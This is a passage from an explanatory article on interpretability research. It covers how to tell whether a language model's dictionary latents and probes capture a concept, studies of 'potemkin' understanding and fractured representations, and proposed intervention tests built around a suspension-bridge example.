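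The experiments on real models don't test new combinations of concepts, because the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. On eight text-classification datasets, using activations from Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% with iterative coding and its own dictionary, 95.6% with a dense probe, and 94.6% with a TopK autoencoder. On the much smaller Pythia 70M, iterative coding scored 92.4% and both other methods 92.2%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

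Their account doesn't explain why Smith and colleagues' dense probe did so well on new inputs. Directions in a space with thousands of dimensions can overlap much less than three directions in a plane, so a concept that didn't accompany the target in training may change a linear probe's output only slightly. Another possible reason is that the harmful-intent test changed the sources and jailbreaks but didn't systematically withhold combinations of concepts. Researchers could test this on a real model by training detectors on texts that mention the bridge with every subject except animals, then testing them on texts that mention both the bridge and animals.

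### Finding out what failed

Suppose a latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in travel writing but is inactive when court records mention it. The model may not represent the bridge when it processes court records. The dictionary may lack a direction for how the model represents the bridge in that text. Or the dictionary may have the right direction, but the encoder fails to activate the latent.

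Before testing these possibilities, researchers should check whether they chose the wrong latent, as may have happened in the answerability study. They can repeat the search using labelled court records, half of which mention the bridge, and score the result on other court records. If a probe on the dictionary's latents now works, the dictionary and encoder have preserved the information, and the researchers originally chose the wrong latent. If it doesn't, the tests below can help find the cause.

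| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the concept on these inputs | Train dense probes on the activations for labelled court records, at several layers | The probes do no better than controls with shuffled labels at any layer |
| The dictionary misses the concept | Keep the dictionary, replace the encoder with iterative coding at the same L0, and train a probe on the resulting strengths | A dense probe on the activations works, but the probe on these strengths doesn't |
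| The encoder misreads the concept | Run the same replacement test | The probe works with iterative coding but not with the encoder's latents |

The replacement test has to keep the number of active latents (L0) the same, because with enough of them active, a probe might find the bridge spread over hundreds of unrelated latents. The test can also show that both the encoder and the dictionary are at fault, if iterative coding recovers some of what the encoder missed but still does worse than the dense probe.

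The test for a missing concept is the least conclusive, because a better probe might find it. A successful probe doesn't show that the model has a single, general feature for the concept, either. If one probe detects the bridge in travel writing and another detects it in court records, but neither works on the other kind of text, the model may encode the bridge differently in each. That would count against such a feature, although the information is present in both.

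In the harmful-intent study, the dense probe scored nearly perfectly on out-of-distribution inputs, so missing information can't explain why the latents failed. Results were worse on the reconstructions, which shows that the autoencoder lost some of that information, but not whether the cause was a poor dictionary or a poor encoder. A test with iterative coding could have separated the two, but Smith and colleagues did not report one.

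A detector's failure therefore doesn't show that the model fails, whether the detector is a dense probe or a latent. The dense probe trained on questions about passages did badly on the celebrity questions, although some latents computed from the same model's activations distinguished the answerable ones. Someone who used only the dense probe might have concluded that the activations didn't reflect whether the model had learned about the person. To find out whether the model itself fails, researchers also have to check its answers.

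## Comparing a feature with how the model applies the concept

GPT-4o can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly. But when Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and it recognised this when they asked about the result.

Suppose GPT-4o has a feature for rhyme that passes all the checks so far. The model may use that feature to explain rhyme and to judge finished lines, but not to choose words as it writes. Or the feature may influence the choice of a word, but less than a preference for one that suits the meaning. In both cases the feature is real and the model uses it, yet the model misapplies the concept. Conversely, a model can give correct answers by using many narrow rules, which fail in cases that none of them covers.

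### Defining a concept and applying it

Short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong, and all their haikus will be wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues formalise this by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant text as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S with this property:

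if a human interpretation f agrees with f* on all of S, then f = f*

Defining a haiku correctly is plausibly a keystone for people, meaning that anyone who can do it understands the concept. A model might answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong about other cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. A test built from keystones is therefore sure to work for models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

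"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to classify examples of the concept, to generate an example under certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong, doubled for classification so that random guessing would score 1.

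| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers | Range across models (potemkin rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) to 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

### How much the potemkin rates prove

The argument depends on how people would answer, since a potemkin is a pattern of answers that no human would give. But the main evidence that people who understood the concepts would pass these tasks is examples of failures that Mancoridis and colleagues considered too basic for such people. Some of the tasks look hard. One asked for a passage that shows two psychological biases and avoids a third, and another asked for a game whose equilibrium has a player choose an action with a given probability. Plenty of economics students could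 define that equilibrium and still get the numbers wrong.

Some of the labels are also debatable. For the biases, three psychologists judged whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as naive cynicism, and the majority judgment was treated as correct. A model whose answer differs from that of two of the three may understand the concept but interpret the post differently.

Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether defining a concept correctly was too easy a test of understanding. They simulated a stricter test that also required several correct classifications, and found that it only modestly improved the chance that a model would answer ten more questions correctly. But if all ten answers have to be right, a model with 90% accuracy passes only about 35% of the time.

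They conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as misunderstanding. To test for incoherence, they had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later asked it to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, but DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 2%, and o3-mini, added for this test, in under 2%. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks, so incoherence explains little of its poor score. The model may have consistent misconceptions, or the extra constraints may have caused the failures.

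In a second procedure, a model wrote new questions related to an exam question it had got right, answered them, and graded its own answers. It disagreed with the expected grade in about 31% of cases, which the paper doubles to get its reported rate of 0.62. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound because the model might also accept wrong answers. Calling it a lower bound assumes that every disagreement is a conceptual error, although some could be one-off mistakes.

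The study gives good evidence that a correct definition was a poor predictor of how these models would apply a concept. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so we can't use their failure rates to estimate how often a model from late 2026 would fail.

### Two ways of adding 36 and 59

A model's explanation of its method can also differ from the method it uses. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path estimated the approximate sum while a parallel path determined that its last digit was 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

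The mismatch between how the model adds and how it explains addition makes sense if it learned to explain from explanations that people wrote, but learned to add by getting answers right. It shows that a correct explanation and a correct answer can come from separate mechanisms, and when they do, neither is good evidence about the other. The model may still understand addition, since people also misdescribe how they reach answers.

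*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites the rough estimate as an example of a heuristic that replaces the proper algorithm. But combining the estimate with the exact last digit can be as accurate as carrying, as long as the estimate is always close enough. If the estimate is 92 and is off by at most four, the sum lies between 88 and 96, and the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

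Othello-GPT is a clearer case of a patchwork. It represents the board and uses that representation to choose its moves, but Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis that found it updates this representation with many narrow rules. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. In Othello itself, a single rule covers every line on the board. So a model can represent something correctly and use that representation, even though it computes it with many separate rules.

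### One picture from two networks

Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the model handles one concept with separate mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the foliage behind it.

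Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. The researchers can also display each hidden neuron as a picture by colouring every pixel according to how active the neuron is there.

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. For the second, they gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to copy the skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks differ internally. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric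 only in the final layer.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, whereas in the trained network such changes distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers chose which examples to print, though they also published the full set. Varying the weights along random directions gave similar results, so the contrast doesn't seem to depend on varying weights individually.

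Nobody could have told the networks apart by looking at the pictures they drew. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent on ordinary observations but behaving differently under intervention. The example also counts against treating compression as understanding, because the most compact network for drawing a skull might have no separate control for the jaw, as Kumar and colleagues point out.

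### Whether the skull tells us about language models

The conventionally trained network learned from only one skull, so its training didn't reward learning that skulls in general are symmetric. Language models train on countless examples of addition, which favors a shared mechanism much more strongly. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might switch to a unified representation, and leave that experiment to future work. They also acknowledge that the architecture of large models may already reduce the problem. The Picbreeder network grew gradually from a simpler one under human selection, so comparing the two networks can't isolate what was wrong with ordinary training.

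Their examples from language models are mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They call this clear evidence of fracture. But a single adding mechanism would make the same mistake if it received a wrong number whenever the prompt was about animals. Only an intervention could distinguish these explanations, such as copying the activations for 3, 2 and 4 from the pencil prompt into the animal prompt.

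GPT-4 answered both questions correctly. Kumar and colleagues say it isn't straightforward to tell whether the model had unified its ways of adding or had learned enough separate ones. A dictionary of latents wouldn't easily settle this, because several latents for one concept could mean that the model's representation of it is fractured or that the dictionary has split a single feature.

### Which representations a model can report and reason with

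Researchers at Anthropic have found a way to distinguish information a model can put into words from information that is merely present. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each layer, they found a direction for every token in the vocabulary that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. To do this, they measured how a small change in the activation h affects the final layer, then averaged over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for token t is

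score = uₜ · (Jh)

where uₜ is the vector the model uses to score t as a possible next word.

They then split the model's representation of each of many concepts into the best approximation that 16 of these word directions could give and the remainder. The approximation accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. The researchers asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and swapped in a different sport using one part or the other at equal strength. The new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the approximation, compared with 5% when they used the remainder.

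The small part also matters for silent reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to represent a spider without naming it. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the large part did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped it from influencing the word directions.

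A concept can be readable in a model's activations without affecting the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Although the word "Spanish" was about equally readable in both tasks, it was not guiding the writing in the second.

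Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output, barely affected its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The strongest version of this ablation reduced performance on two-step reasoning almost to zero. A model can therefore pass a broad exam without many of the word directions it needs to combine facts. This might help explain potemkins, if defining a concept and applying it rely on different representations, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test that.

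A separate test comes closer to what Evans required of a concept. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed accordingly, so the same vector served several different operations. However, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words.

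The method can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "Golden Gate Bridge" would appear as separate words. It also can't show how concepts are combined, and nobody can interpret some of its readings. The directions are linked to speech partly because the researchers defined them by their effect on words. The results on silent reasoning and on Spanish are more informative because the definition didn't guarantee them. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although *J-Space*, an outside walkthrough, includes a small example on an open model.

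### Understanding alongside shortcuts

These mismatches are all consistent with Beckmann and Queloz's view. They expect sophisticated mechanisms to coexist with shallow ones, including memorised passages and crude heuristics, and think that acquiring the better mechanisms doesn't remove the others. On this view, neither a failed haiku nor a correct one shows whether the model has the concept, because a cruder mechanism may have produced it.

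They regard this parallel use of different mechanisms as unlike human thinking, though the difference may be one of degree. Most adults, for example, know by rote that 7 × 8 is 56 and also understand multiplication.

A model may plausibly both understand a concept and use shortcuts, which fits the evidence from addition and from the Spanish passage. But if people attribute every success to understanding and every failure to a shortcut, no evidence can count against the claim that the model understands. To avoid this, researchers have to predict which answers depend on the feature before they intervene on it.

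### A joint test for one concept

Suppose a latent for the concept "suspension bridge" has passed the earlier checks. In a suspension bridge, the deck hangs from main cables slung over towers. In a cable-stayed bridge, straight cables run from the towers to the deck. The two are easy to confuse, so a cable-stayed bridge is a good near miss.

Researchers would write many questions for each of four tasks, test them on people who can define the term, and drop the questions these people often get wrong. They would then record the model's answers and whether the feature is active on each question. Next, they would replace the feature with the one for cable-stayed bridges wherever a question mentions a suspension bridge, and change nothing else. The table shows what should happen if the model uses a single representation for all four tasks.

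| Task | Question | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | What holds up the deck of a suspension bridge? | Hangers from main cables slung over the towers | Straight cables from the towers |
| Classification | Is this a suspension bridge? (The description mentions a curved main cable with vertical hangers.) | Yes | No |
| New case | How could someone turn two trees, some rope and some planks into a suspension bridge? | Sling ropes over the trees and hang the planks from them | Run ropes from the trees straight to the planks |
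| Inference | Does a suspension bridge usually need heavy anchorages on the banks? | Yes | No |

The swap needs the same controls as steering and ablation, and the researchers should choose its strength using a separate set of questions. Answers about arch bridges should stay the same. If the model needs the feature, removing it without a replacement should worsen performance on all four tasks.

We have to compare the results question by question. Suppose the model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and the feature is inactive on 10. If the two were unrelated, we would expect them to overlap on about one question. If they overlap on eight or nine, the model's errors are probably related to the feature being inactive, and activating it should correct some of them.

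If the swap changes the model's definition but not its answer about the rope bridge, the model applies the concept by some other means, even if it normally applies it correctly. If the latent is correctly active but the answer is wrong, the error probably occurs in a later step. If the latent for suspension bridges is active on a cable-stayed bridge, and correcting the activation also corrects the answer, the model has misrepresented the bridge in Harding's sense.

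If none of the answers change, the researchers may have swapped the wrong direction. They should repeat the swap with a direction from a probe before concluding that the model relies on shortcuts. Even the swaps between countries, months, animals and number words failed more than half the time at normal strength, so a few failures are only weak evidence of shortcuts.

In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, removing the word directions hurt Claude's performance on arithmetic problems much less when it wrote out its steps, probably because it could read intermediate results from its own text. A model that has already written "the main cable carries the deck" could likewise recover the concept from that sentence after a swap. Researchers should therefore run each question once with a direct answer and once with written reasoning, and in the second case keep the swap in place while the model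 writes.
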